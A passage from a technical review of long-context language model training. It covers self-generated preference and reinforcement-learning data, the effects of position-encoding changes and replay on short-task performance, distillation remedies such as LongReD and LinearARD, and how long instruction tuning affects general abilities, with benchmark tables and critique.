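| Before training | 34.4 | 44.0 | 48.6 |
| Instruction tuning on long inputs | 45.3 | 59.5 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary DPO on long inputs | 46.9 | 62.2 | 49.0 |
| LongPO, on SoLoPO's data | 43.7 | 52.2 | 48.1 |
| SoLoPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 48.1 |

SoLoPO beat ordinary DPO by less than a point on the first two tests, but by 35.2 to 29.7 on LongBench v2. A version based on ORPO, another preference method, scored higher on the first two, with 49.5 and 65.1. Its advantage over ordinary ORPO is harder to judge, because the paper lists identical LongBench scores for ordinary ORPO and instruction tuning, which looks like a copying error.

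The short-context scores are all within about a point of each other. Even plain instruction tuning did little damage, perhaps because the training set had only 5,000 examples, with inputs of about 7,500 tokens. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether SoLoPO prevents forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning on synthetic questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The model learns from its own outputs, but something still has to supply the questions and judge the answers.

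In *SPELL*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave one model three jobs. As questioner, it first sees only five documents from a larger set and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it gets the whole set and makes eight attempts at the question. As verifier, it compares each attempt with the reference answer eight times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it contains the reference answer word for word or if a majority of the eight comparisons accept it, and 0 otherwise.

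The questioner earns most when the responder succeeds half the time. If r is the share of successful attempts, its reward is

reward = exp( −(r − 0.5)² / (2 × (1/6)²) )

The questioner gets a reward of 1 for a question that the responder answers correctly in four of eight attempts, 0.32 for six and 0.08 for seven. It gets nothing for questions that the responder always or never gets right, and a penalty for questions that the responder can answer without the documents. The questioner also sees up to three recently solved questions and has to write harder ones. When Yang and colleagues stopped training the questioner, the final score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 47.2 to 42.6.

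That score is an average over six long-document tests, up from 38.2 before training. Training used inputs of at most 16,000 tokens, but the gain was almost as large at 100,000 tokens (38.4 to 46.5). Yang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which raised Qwen2.5 7B nearly as high, to 45.9. For a stronger 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, self-play added 2 points, while the fixed questions gave no gain. Matching questions to the model's current ability seems to matter more as the model improves.

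Rewarding only the final answer wastes information when an attempt gets nearly everything right. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* introduces LongPAS to address this. A program links facts from Wikipedia articles into chains of 2 to 30 steps, and a stronger model turns each chain into a question. The researchers kept only the questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts, which left 2,012 of 14,577.

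As in many such methods, each attempt gets an "advantage", its reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts succeed, a wrong one has an advantage of −1, and ordinary training makes every step in it less likely. LongPAS multiplies the advantage of each step in a wrong attempt by

1 − valid × similarity

where "valid" is 1 if a judge model finds the step correct and 0 if not, and "similarity" measures how close the step is to a reference solution. A correct step with a similarity of 0.8 then gets −0.2 instead of −1, while an incorrect step keeps the full penalty.

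| Qwen3 4B | FRAMES | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 37.3 |
| Instruction tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 55.1 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 42.1 |
| LongPAS | 64.9 | 42.9 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the new questions. LongPAS added 4 points on FRAMES and less than 1 on LongBench v2. FRAMES consists of questions that need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles to answer, much like the training data.

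The main results of both studies are for long-document questions only, so they don't show what reinforcement learning did to general performance.

### Do a model's own answers cause less forgetting?

Another model's answers contain wording and reasoning that the student assigns low probability to, so learning to reproduce them may require larger changes to its weights. The student already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change the weights less. This would explain why SEALONG left scores on short-context tasks unchanged.

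To isolate this effect, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions with identical settings, one on the model's own answers and the other on another model's answers, and then give both copies the same short-context tests. None of the available comparisons meets all of these conditions.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model forgets less when trained on its own answers. They tuned Llama separately on its own answers and on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, and its own answers led to a higher average score on long tasks, 52.4 against 50.9. But they report this comparison only for long tasks, so it shows that a model's own answers can be good training data, but not whether they reduce forgetting.

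LongPAS makes a similar comparison. The model in training is normally given the chain of facts and writes the reference solution in its own words. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it instead, the FRAMES score fell from 64.9 to 62.9. FRAMES is again a long-context task, though, and the reference solution only adjusts the penalties. The drop on LongBench v2 after instruction tuning on a stronger model's reasoning also fits the argument, but who wrote the text is not the only difference between that tuning and reinforcement learning, which also learns from failed attempts.

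The LongPO experiments suggest that training on a model's own answers isn't enough by itself to preserve its general performance. Mistral lost much of its general performance after instruction tuning on answers it had written itself. Part of the reason may be the learning rate, which was 40 times higher than LongPO's. Ordinary DPO also reduced general performance, even at LongPO's low rate, although it trains the model away from rejected answers that the model wrote too. When Chen and colleagues added their constraint to instruction tuning, the short-context scores stayed level with the original model's.

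A model doesn't seem to need training on its own answers to keep its general performance. *WildLong* tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers by GPT-4 at a low learning rate, and the model's average score on short-context tests did not fall. Training a model on its own answers may still help, but there is more direct evidence that LongPO's constraint protects general performance.

### What a model can't teach itself

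If a model misreads a passage, LongPO trains it to repeat the mistake when given the whole document. SEALONG has the same problem when most of the 32 sampled answers share an error. Li and colleagues found that the most typical answer was still much worse than the best one, and that sampling more than 32 answers helped little. In SPELL, the responder learns nothing useful from a question that the model never gets right, because all eight attempts get the same reward.

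Some tasks also have no short version. Counting words throughout a text, for example, requires the whole text. On RULER's word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, Mistral scored 46.8 after LongPO's first round and 44.5 after the third, while its retrieval score rose from 91.4 to 94.4. Sun and colleagues give translation as another example. Every sentence must be translated, so the short input is the same as the long one, and their method reduces to ordinary preference training.

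A model can learn from questions that it answers correctly only occasionally, which loosens this limit. Yang and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight attempts at a question was correct. Self-play raised this rate from 66.9 to 74.5 per cent for their 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 68.1 per cent for training on the fixed questions. The original model might have solved some of the newly solved questions if given more attempts. If a model would never answer a question correctly, even from the relevant page, the correct answer has to come from another source.

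## Why general abilities fall when the window is extended, and how they can be kept

Several of the extended models described above did worse on short tests than the models they came from. He and colleagues' million-token model lost 3 points on MMLU. Synthetic training data may be a cause, but extension also changes the position encoding and usually involves further training on long texts. Researchers have measured the effects of those two steps in models that were not trained on synthetic questions about long documents. People wrote most of the training texts in these experiments, and some of the experiments involved no training at all, so any losses had causes other than synthetic long data.

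### The cost of new positions

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* reports that changing the angles in Llama 3 8B's position encoding, before any further training, lowered its MMLU score from 66.5 to 64.7 and its GSM8K score from 44.7 to 40.1. The weights were the same and the questions were short, so the new angles must have caused the drop.

Position interpolation does far more damage. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (*LinearARD*, 2026) used it to extend three models to 32,000 tokens, dividing positions by eight for Llama 2 and by four for the others. The table gives the average of eight short tests.

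| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Positions divided, no training | 34.2 | 33.5 | 33.0 |
| After 4.25 million tokens of plain training | 41.0 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| After 256 million tokens of plain training | 52.2 | 58.8 | 57.3 |

Interpolation lowered Llama 3's MMLU score from 65.4 to 24.2 before any further training, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Its score on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, fell from 72.2 to 4.0. This is probably because interpolation, unlike a higher RoPE base, shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions. Just 256 million tokens of ordinary next-token training repaired most of the damage, bringing Llama 3's average back to within about 2 points of the original.

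*AdaRoPE* (2026) confirms that new positions can do harm without any forgetting. It froze the model's weights, so the model couldn't forget anything, and tuned only the rotation speeds and the scaling of attention, separately for each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). Scores on short inputs still fell, though generally by less than with YaRN, which scales every head in the same way.

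Changing how a model encodes positions can also damage a specific ability. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts sequences of medical events rather than language. When its developers doubled its window to 16,384 tokens with YaRN, it began to omit the tokens that mark the end of a patient's encounter as prompts grew longer. They returned to the original position angles, which preserved this structure better, and trained on another 435.6 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues had found that training without a position change hardly extends the window, but they trained their model much less. Leaving the positions unchanged may be practical for a small extension with a very large amount of further training.

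### How far training undoes the change

Dong and colleagues used two measures to find out how much of the change remains after training. Both compare the original and the extended model on the same text, which must fit in the original window. At each layer, a model represents every token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. If h is the original model's hidden state for token t and ĥ is the extended model's, then for a text of T tokens

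similarity = (1/T) × Σ (h · ĥ) / (|h| × |ĥ|)

The result is 1 if every pair of lists points in the same direction. The other measure compares attention weights. If a is the weight that the original model gives to token j when it updates token t, and â is the extended model's weight, then

divergence = (1/T) × Σ a × log(a / â), summed over every t and every j up to t

This is 0 if the weights are identical. If a token splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two positions in the original model and 0.6 to 0.4 in the extended model, that token contributes 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23.

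Dong and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, each for a different target context length. For each version, they raised the RoPE base and trained on a billion tokens. They also tested an existing model from Gradient AI.

| Target window, in tokens | Similarity before training | Similarity after | Divergence before (× 10⁻⁵) | Divergence after (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
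| 128,000 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262,000 (Gradient AI) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

The training loss does not reward similarity to the original model, but the extended models still moved back towards it, presumably because the old activations were good at predicting text. They never fully returned, and Dong and colleagues call the remaining difference distribution drift.

To see whether drift matters, they trained a series of models that differed only in the RoPE base. Each was trained on 256 million tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens. The original model has a base of 500,000 and scores 64.8 on MMLU.

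| RoPE base | Similarity after training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.943 | 62.2 |
| 50 million | 0.934 | 62.0 |
| 500 million | 0.924 | 60.9 |
| 5 billion | 0.915 | 60.4 |
| 50 billion | 0.908 | 59.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.856 | 56.5 |

The scores fall steadily as the base rises, and the amount of training can't explain the decline because it was the same throughout. But the extreme values are far outside normal practice. Developers commonly use bases of roughly 5 to 50 million for windows of up to 128,000 tokens, and over that range the scores differed by only 0.2 points.

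Among settings of ordinary size, the largest drop from one setting to the next is 2.6 points, between the original model and the mildest extension. Dong and colleagues didn't train a model with the base left at 500,000, so some of that drop may come from the training itself. The ProLong researchers tried keeping the old base, but short-context scores after long-context training were no better. For an ordinary extension, the new positions seem to account for little of the loss that remains after training.

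Dong and colleagues also offer a proof that a larger base changes attention more, but it shows only that an upper limit on the change rises with the base. A higher limit allows a larger change without guaranteeing one. The limit is above zero even when the two bases are equal and the attention scores don't change at all, so the measurements are much better evidence than the proof.

### What the training itself costs

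Dong and colleagues name catastrophic forgetting as the other cause. They trained Llama 3 on 32,000-token sequences and tested it during training on MMLU, TriviaQA, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HumanEval (short programming problems). In their plots, the scores recovered during roughly the first 32 steps, or about 65 million tokens, and then gradually declined over the rest of the 512 steps. The position encoding stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the later decline.

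Two models in the same series had a base of 50 million and a 32,000-token window. One was trained at these settings directly and scored 62.0 on MMLU. The other was first trained on 256 million tokens with a 16,000-token window, so it had twice as much training in total, and it scored 60.7. The gap is another hint, but each model was trained only once, and chance could account for part of it.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) repeats this account of drift and forgetting. It is less clear what makes the model forget. Dong and colleagues blame the length of the texts. When they replaced half of the long texts with 8,000-token texts, PIQA rose from 74.1 to 78.2, slightly above the original model's score, and TriviaQA rose from 70.7 to 72.8, but MMLU rose by only half a point.

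However, most of their long texts were shorter documents packed together to reach the target length. About 80 per cent of the material was web pages and 4 per cent was books. Dong and colleagues also didn't train the original model on the same material at its original length and with its original positions. Llama 3 might have got worse with that training too, if the material was poorer than what Meta had used. So it's hard to say how much of the forgetting comes from length and how much from a change of content.

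The ProLong results suggest that the content of the short training texts matters a great deal. Scores on short-context tasks fell steadily as the share of long text rose, and the researchers settled on 60 per cent long and 40 per cent short as the best compromise. When they then kept the long texts the same and changed only the short ones, GSM8K scores ranged from 39.4 to 46.6, compared with the model's original 44.7.

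The best mixture, called ShortMix, adds varied sources to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. FineWeb-Edu did poorly by itself, although it was designed to help with knowledge tests like MMLU. Another web collection, DCLM-Baseline, did well on every short test except GSM8K, a mathematics test. Changing two-fifths of the data, while keeping the positions and the long texts the same, therefore changed the GSM8K score by seven points. Mathematics seems to need mathematical text in the mixture, not just a generally good web collection.

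### How much short text to replay

ShortMix is a form of replay, and later developers have used more replay. *Olmo 3* compares two mixtures in trial extensions of 10 billion tokens. The average on a group of short tests fell by 2.5 points with 66 per cent long text and by 0.8 points with 34 per cent. The developers chose the mixture with 34 per cent.

In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison at Tencent that included training on short text alone. They extended the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 128,000 tokens and averaged its scores on seven short tests of language, common sense and reasoning.

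| Qwen2.5 3B | Average on short tests |
|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1 |
| After 6 billion tokens, all long documents or packed texts | 59.0 to 59.5 |
| After 10 billion tokens, all short documents | 60.0 |
| After 10 billion tokens, 66 per cent short and 34 per cent long | 59.8 |

The model trained only on short documents also had its window extended, and its average hardly changed. So, at least on these tests, extending the window and training on 10 billion more tokens doesn't have to lower the average. Adding long documents lowered it by about 0.2 points. That difference is tiny but probably real, because Jia and colleagues trained each of the 10-billion-token versions three times and the results varied by only about 0.1.

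The average stayed steady even though individual scores rose and fell. With short documents only, the score on the harder set of ARC science questions rose from 45.1 to 48.2, while the score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, fell from 30.0 to 26.3. The short documents came from a collection *Olmo 3*'s developers prepared for a late stage of training, and the model evidently learned new things from some of them. Good short data may therefore keep the average steady partly by making up for losses rather than preventing them.

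There are two more reasons for caution. None of the seven tests covers mathematics or code, where the largest losses appeared in the other studies. The main experiments also used a learning rate one-twentieth of Dong and colleagues', which could explain why even the model trained without short documents lost only about a point.

The choice of long documents made almost no difference to short-context scores. Jia and colleagues compared random long documents with ones in which many tokens become easier to predict when the model can see distant text, an idea they took from Fang and colleagues. In the mixture with 66 per cent short text, the selected documents raised the HELMET average from 50.7 to 55.3, and the two short-context averages were identical to one decimal place. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 63.4 or 63.5 with each mixture. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell slightly more,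 from 62.1 with short text only to 61.7 with random long documents and 61.4 with selected ones.

### Training the model to resemble its old self

Replay gives the model suitable texts and leaves it to find its own way back. LongReD, Dong and colleagues' method, uses the original model as a teacher, and training combines three losses:

1. The long loss is ordinary next-token prediction on texts of the target length.
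2. The short loss is the negative of the similarity defined above. The original and the extended model process the same 1,024-token text, and training pushes their hidden states together in a few chosen layers.
3. The short-to-long loss uses a text that fills the original window. The original model gets ordinary position numbers and the extended model gets numbers with gaps, as in *PoSE*. Training pushes their last layers together, so that the model treats a text the same way when its parts seem far apart.

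The total is

loss = long + α₁ × short + α₂ × short-to-long

with α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10 for a 32,000-token window. The three kinds of text share a billion tokens in the ratio 4:3:1. The method costs little extra. At 32,000 tokens it took as long as training on long text only, and at 128,000 tokens it took about a fifth less time, because half of its tokens come from much shorter texts.

Matching the original model too closely harms long-context performance. The short loss covers six layers: the last one and those where attention has changed most. Matching every layer lowered the RULER score from 85.0 to 81.5. Matching on 8,192-token texts instead of 1,024-token ones lowered it to 75.5, with no clear benefit on short tests. Dong and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that hidden states also carry information about position. If the extended model matches the original right up to the old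 context limit, it represents positions just before and just after that limit very differently.

The LongReD paper compares its method with two simpler remedies. Model merging averages each weight of the extended model with the corresponding weight of the original. Attention-only tuning trains only the attention blocks, where RoPE acts. It freezes the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are thought to store much of a model's knowledge. The short-text average covers 17 tests in five groups: general, coding, mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense. For the two simpler remedies, this average is recalculated from the group scores.

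| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 tokens | Average on short tests | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.16 | – |
| Plain training on long text | 51.00 | 82.80 |
| The same, merged with the original | 53.52 | 83.38 |
| Attention-only tuning | 53.84 | 85.86 |
| LongReD | 54.85 | 84.98 |

LongReD recovered over 90 per cent of the lost general performance, compared with nearly 70 per cent for attention-only tuning and about 60 per cent for merging. But attention-only tuning had the highest RULER score and needs no teacher model or special loss functions, so it may be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants a working long-context model.

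Attention-only tuning keeps the feed-forward weights fixed and avoids much of the loss of general ability, so plain training probably changes those weights more than the longer window requires. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports a related pattern in a 1.1-billion-parameter model, where some groups of hidden-state dimensions changed a lot during extension and others changed little.

Either of LongReD's two matching losses alone prevents most of the decline on short tasks. The recalculated average is 54.3 without the short loss and 54.6 without the short-to-long loss. Dong and colleagues describe the effect of removing the short loss as a significant decline on short tasks, but it is small compared with the 4 points lost in plain training.

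More than half of those 4 points came from coding, and most of the coding loss came from HumanEval. The model's score there fell from 34.8 to 14.0, while its score on MBPP, another set of programming problems, fell only from 48.3 to 44.6. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. The model may have kept its ability to program but stopped giving answers in the form the test required. LongReD brought the HumanEval score back to 35.4.

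### When matching costs long-context ability

At 128,000 tokens, LongReD's advantage on short tests came with a lower RULER score.

| Window of 128,000 tokens | Llama 3 8B, short tests | Llama 3 8B, RULER | Mistral 7B, short tests | Mistral 7B, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.16 | – | 51.09 | – |
| Plain training on long text | 50.14 | 69.70 | 40.68 | 44.63 |
| LongReD, middle positions favoured | 54.03 | 64.93 | 46.30 | 58.37 |
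| LongReD, uniform positions | 53.85 | 68.41 | 47.69 | 53.60 |

The two versions differ in how they number the middle part of the text in the short-to-long loss. Favouring positions near the middle of the window lowered Llama's RULER score by nearly 5 points, and uniform numbering lowered it by just over 1. Dong and colleagues suspect that the first version trained some other positions too little. Mistral, by contrast, did better on RULER with either version than with plain training, but its scores were low throughout. It also lost far more general ability than Llama did, and LongReD recovered only about two-thirds of that.

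Yang and colleagues got less favourable results with LongReD. They extended the context window to 32,000 tokens by interpolating positions, and trained on 256 million tokens. Llama 3 averaged 59.1 on short tests with LongReD and 58.8 with plain training, but it scored 67.9 on RULER with LongReD and 81.3 without it. Mistral did better with LongReD than with plain training on both, by 2.1 points on short tests and 7 on RULER. LongReD's benefits seem to depend on the model and on how its positions have been changed.

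Yang and colleagues think hidden states are the wrong thing to match, because the damage occurs inside attention and hidden states are its output. Their method, LinearARD, works on the last layer. For each token, it measures how similar the token's query is to the queries of earlier tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It does the same with keys and with values. Training minimises the divergence between these weights and the original model's, and updates only the attention parameters.

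With 4.25 million tokens of training, LinearARD restored Llama 3's average on short-context tasks to 57.5, while plain training on the same number of tokens reached 46.7. So little training can cause hardly any forgetting, so nearly all of the loss at this stage must be drift. With 256 million tokens, LinearARD's advantage over plain training shrank to half a point for Llama 3 but was still nearly 3 points for Mistral, which suggests that its main benefit is faster recovery.

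LinearARD's two stages also show that a model can recover its behaviour on short texts without learning to use long ones. For Llama 2, the first stage, matching, brought the short average to 51.7, but the model scored only 36.8 on RULER. The second stage, a further 2 million tokens of plain training on long sequences, raised the RULER score to 63.2 and left the short average almost unchanged, at 51.9.

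### A collapse in three reading tests

One result in the LongReD study seems to contradict the findings above about replay. Mixing in short texts helped in Dong and colleagues' early analysis, which reported four tests. But in the main results, plain training on the mixed data gave an average of 45.86 on short-text tests, more than 5 points below training on long text alone. The scores on individual reading tests show where the difference comes from.

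| Llama 3 8B, 32,000 tokens | SQuAD v2 | QuAC | DROP | TriviaQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.1 | 35.7 | 53.2 | 75.4 | 82.6 |
| Long text only | 66.6 | 34.0 | 50.5 | 70.7 | 83.1 |
| Mixed data, plain training | 0.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 | 72.6 | 82.6 |
| Mixed data, LongReD | 74.2 | 34.4 | 49.1 | 74.2 | 82.3 |

The early analysis did not include the three tests on which scores collapsed. On the four tests it included, the two sets of results agree closely, so they do not contradict each other about replay.

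Dong and colleagues don't explain the collapse. A loss of reading ability is unlikely, because the model did as well as before on BoolQ, which also consists of questions about a passage, but with yes-or-no answers. SQuAD v2, QuAC and DROP require a short phrase or number, and the score depends on how much the model's words overlap with the reference answer. A model that understands the passage can still score close to zero if it rambles or gives an empty answer.

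Other results fit this explanation. At 128,000 tokens, scores on the same three tests collapsed again and MBPP fell to 6.1, although HumanEval did not fall. Mistral did not collapse under the same recipe. The LongReD model was trained on the same texts as the mixed-data model and did not collapse either, so the texts alone weren't enough to cause the collapse.

Recalculated without the three tests, the averages are 58.2 for the original model, 54.2 for long text only, 54.4 for mixed data and 57.9 for LongReD. Replay then helps by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, much less than in the work of Jia and colleagues or *Olmo 3*. LongReD's lead over training on long text alone is about as large as before, but its lead over the mixed-data model shrinks from 9 points to 3.5, so the collapse does distort that comparison.

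### Does longer training remove the loss?

Dong and colleagues saw these losses after what they call lightweight training, on no more than a few billion tokens. But they point out that some short-text abilities stayed the same or improved after Xiong and colleagues and Meta trained on more than 100 billion tokens.

This is hard to reconcile with their own curve, in which scores recovered quickly and then fell as training went on. The ProLong model's short-context scores did the reverse, dipping at first and then recovering over 40 billion tokens. The most obvious difference is the data. Dong and colleagues plotted their curve for a model trained only on packed long sequences, whereas more than a third of ProLong's text was short material chosen to protect general performance. Xiong and colleagues used variations on Llama 2's own pretraining mixture, so their 400 billion tokens included a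 very large amount of replay.

Longer training probably worsens the loss if the mixture is wrong, while a good mixture gives the model time to recover. A very long run doesn't seem necessary, since Jia and colleagues kept the average score within 0.3 points of the original model's with 10 billion tokens. But their model was small and they didn't test mathematics or code, which might still need a longer run. Settling this would require training one model on the same mixture for 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens, with the same learning-rate schedule, and testing all of its abilities at each point.

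## What tuning on long synthetic instructions does to general performance

Most of the losses described so far arose before any tuning on questions and answers. Tuning on long synthetic instructions could add to those losses, leave them unchanged or reverse them, and the results already mentioned are mixed. The million-token model from He and colleagues lost 3 points on MMLU, while *WildLong* left Llama 3.1's average on short tests unchanged. He and colleagues also adjusted the position encoding during training, so the synthetic data may have caused only part of their model's loss.

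### Long instructions against short ones

The most favourable result comes from *When Long Helps Short*. The researchers tuned five copies of the ProLong base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a 512,000-token window, on five public data sets. Each copy got 1 billion tokens and the same learning rate. They then ran nine short tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and common sense. The last column gives the average without GSM8K and LAMBADA, calculated from the individual scores.

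| Tuning data | Average example, in tokens | Nine short tests | GSM8K | HumanEval | LAMBADA | Other seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (short) | 568 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Tulu v2 (short) | 1,759 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 49.4 | 64.2 | 55.8 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 58.2 | 68.8 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 55.7 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 58.3 | 68.8 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 55.2 |

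All three long data sets gave better results than both short ones, and the researchers conclude that long instruction tuning improves short-context performance. But they give no scores for the model before tuning, so the experiment only compares these five data sets with each other, and all five could have made the model worse.

Much of the apparent benefit comes from the comparison with UltraChat, which did badly at mathematics and code. Tulu v2 is less than a point behind the best long data set, and that gap depends on two tests, GSM8K and LAMBADA. On GSM8K, all five scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests the researchers used 64 questions rather than the full 1,319. A score from so few questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain the GSM8K differences between Tulu v2 and the long data sets. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the long data sets lead by 5 to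 7 points, which is probably a real gain. On the other seven tests, Tulu v2 has the highest average.

The fixed budget also meant the model trained on the UltraChat conversations about eight times and on Tulu v2 less than twice. Repetition alone can't explain UltraChat's low scores, because LongAlpaca is just as small and scored well.

*When Long Helps Short* doesn't say whether its long data were synthetic, but other papers describe them that way. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes LongAlpaca and LongMIT as questions and answers that language models wrote about long texts. *LongMagpie* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatQA2 as a mixture of synthetic instructions that includes LongAlpaca and answers by GPT-4. UltraChat is also machine-written, so the experiment compares long synthetic data with short synthetic data.

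### What the tuning changed inside the model

To find out where the difference lies, the researchers swapped parts between the copy tuned on UltraChat and the copy tuned on ChatQA2. They first swapped all the attention weights and tested the hybrids on GSM8K.

| GSM8K score | Everything else from UltraChat | Everything else from ChatQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from UltraChat | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Attention from ChatQA2 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

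The researchers read this as evidence that long instructions improve attention. The table supports a broader conclusion, because the score was low only when both halves of the model came from UltraChat. Using either half of the ChatQA2 model recovered most of the difference.

They then swapped the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's knowledge seems to be stored. Giving the UltraChat model ChatQA2's feed-forward layers raised its score on questions about capital cities from 90.0 to 92.4 per cent. On 200 questions from Natural Questions, the same swap raised its score from 40.7 to 45.7, compared with 50.6 for the complete ChatQA2 model. The reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's score on both sets of questions.

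To test single attention heads, the researchers also hid a sentence in up to 512 tokens of unrelated text and counted how often the token a head attended to most was also the token the model wrote next. Of the heads that do this regularly, 35 did it more in the ChatQA2 model and 11 did it more in the UltraChat model. Training on long documents seems to have also made the model better at finding information in short passages, which would fit the gain on LAMBADA.

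All of these comparisons use UltraChat, the weakest of the five data sets on the short tests. A swap with the Tulu v2 model would have been a better test of whether length made the difference.

### How much the choice of data set matters

Chen and colleagues, at Tencent, compared nine data sets, taking 2,048 examples from each of seven public synthetic collections and two mixtures of their own, LongForge-1 and LongForge-N. On each set they tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 4B, which have had no instruction tuning, so that the models would learn to follow instructions only from the new data. They repeated each run three times with different samples and averaged the results over nine short tests.

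| Tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B, nine tests | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen3.5 4B, nine tests | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALONG | 56.07 | 34.27 | 31.31 | 60.21 | 53.35 |
| LongMIT | 58.76 | 51.28 | 21.10 | 65.58 | 71.95 |
| LongFaith | 59.29 | 43.12 | 39.27 | 64.80 | 67.80 |
| LongReward | 59.84 | 44.63 | 37.20 | 66.09 | 74.98 |
| LongAlign | 59.89 | 47.10 | 38.62 | 66.70 | 79.73 |
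| LongMagpie | 61.35 | 48.47 | 48.09 | 68.08 | 80.62 |
| LongAlpaca | 61.94 | 42.69 | 42.30 | 68.76 | 83.55 |
| LongForge-1 | 62.42 | 53.61 | 43.21 | 67.97 | 80.59 |
| LongForge-N | 64.46 | 60.06 | 48.72 | 68.36 | 79.53 |

The choice of data set changed the average by more than 8 points on each model, and Qwen's GSM8K score by 30. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the models before tuning, so the table ranks the data sets but doesn't show whether tuning on any of them caused forgetting.

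Tuning may have lowered Llama's MMLU scores. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored about 65 in the studies of window extension, and every score in the table is lower. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the LongMagpie data, the MMLU score had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs. Training on a different sample of 2,048 examples is very unlikely to change the model's knowledge that much, but it could easily change how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

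SEALONG's last place doesn't fairly reflect the method, because Chen and colleagues trained base models to imitate only the better answers. Li and colleagues had used pairs of better and worse answers to train models that could already follow instructions, and Llama's average on short tests stayed the same.

Input length does not explain the ranking. LongFaith has the shortest examples, at about 2,700 tokens, and LongMIT the longest, at about 78,000, yet their averages are within a point of each other on both models. Answer length may matter more, at least for mathematics. On Llama, the three data sets with the longest answers gave the three highest GSM8K scores, and LongMIT, with the shortest answers, gave the lowest. A model tuned only on brief answers may stop writing out its working. The pattern is weaker on Qwen, where LongAlpaca came first with fairly short answers.

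### Following instructions suffers more than knowledge

None of the tests in these two comparisons measures whether a model still follows instructions. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this directly and also tested the model before tuning. They tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which could already follow instructions, to answer questions from documents that a search system had found. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

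Tuning on CRAG, a set of such questions, lowered the model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 71.9 to 48.8 and its MATH score from 69.6 to 65.6. Its MMLU score fell only from 74.2 to 73.7, so a study that reported only MMLU would have found almost no forgetting. Training all the weights lowered the other two scores further, to 45.1 on IFEval and 53.8 on MATH.

Huang and colleagues then increased the length of the training inputs by adding documents.

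| Average training input | IFEval, ordinary tuning | IFEval, with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 58.23 | 63.03 |
| 4,000 tokens | 56.19 | 62.48 |
| 6,000 tokens | 52.87 | 55.82 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.28 | 57.67 |

Ordinary tuning did more damage as the inputs grew, but most of the loss doesn't depend on length. Tuning on 2,000-token inputs lowered the model's score by nearly 14 points, and going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered it by another 8. The longer inputs probably also contained more irrelevant text, so length may not be the only thing that changed. Huang and colleagues don't name the data set they used for this comparison or say whether a model wrote it, so the result applies to document questions in general, not specifically to synthetic ones.

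Their remedy, SelfAug, uses the part of each example that the training loss normally ignores. It also runs the original model on the documents and the question, and at every token it compares the two models' predictions of what comes next. If p(w) is the probability that the tuned model gives to a possible next token w, and p₀(w) is the original model's, then

penalty = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / p₀(w) ), summed over every possible next token

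loss = answer loss + α × penalty

with α usually 0.5. The penalty is the kind of divergence that Dong and colleagues used to compare attention weights, applied here to predictions. It keeps the model's reading of the input close to what it was, while leaving it free to learn new answers.

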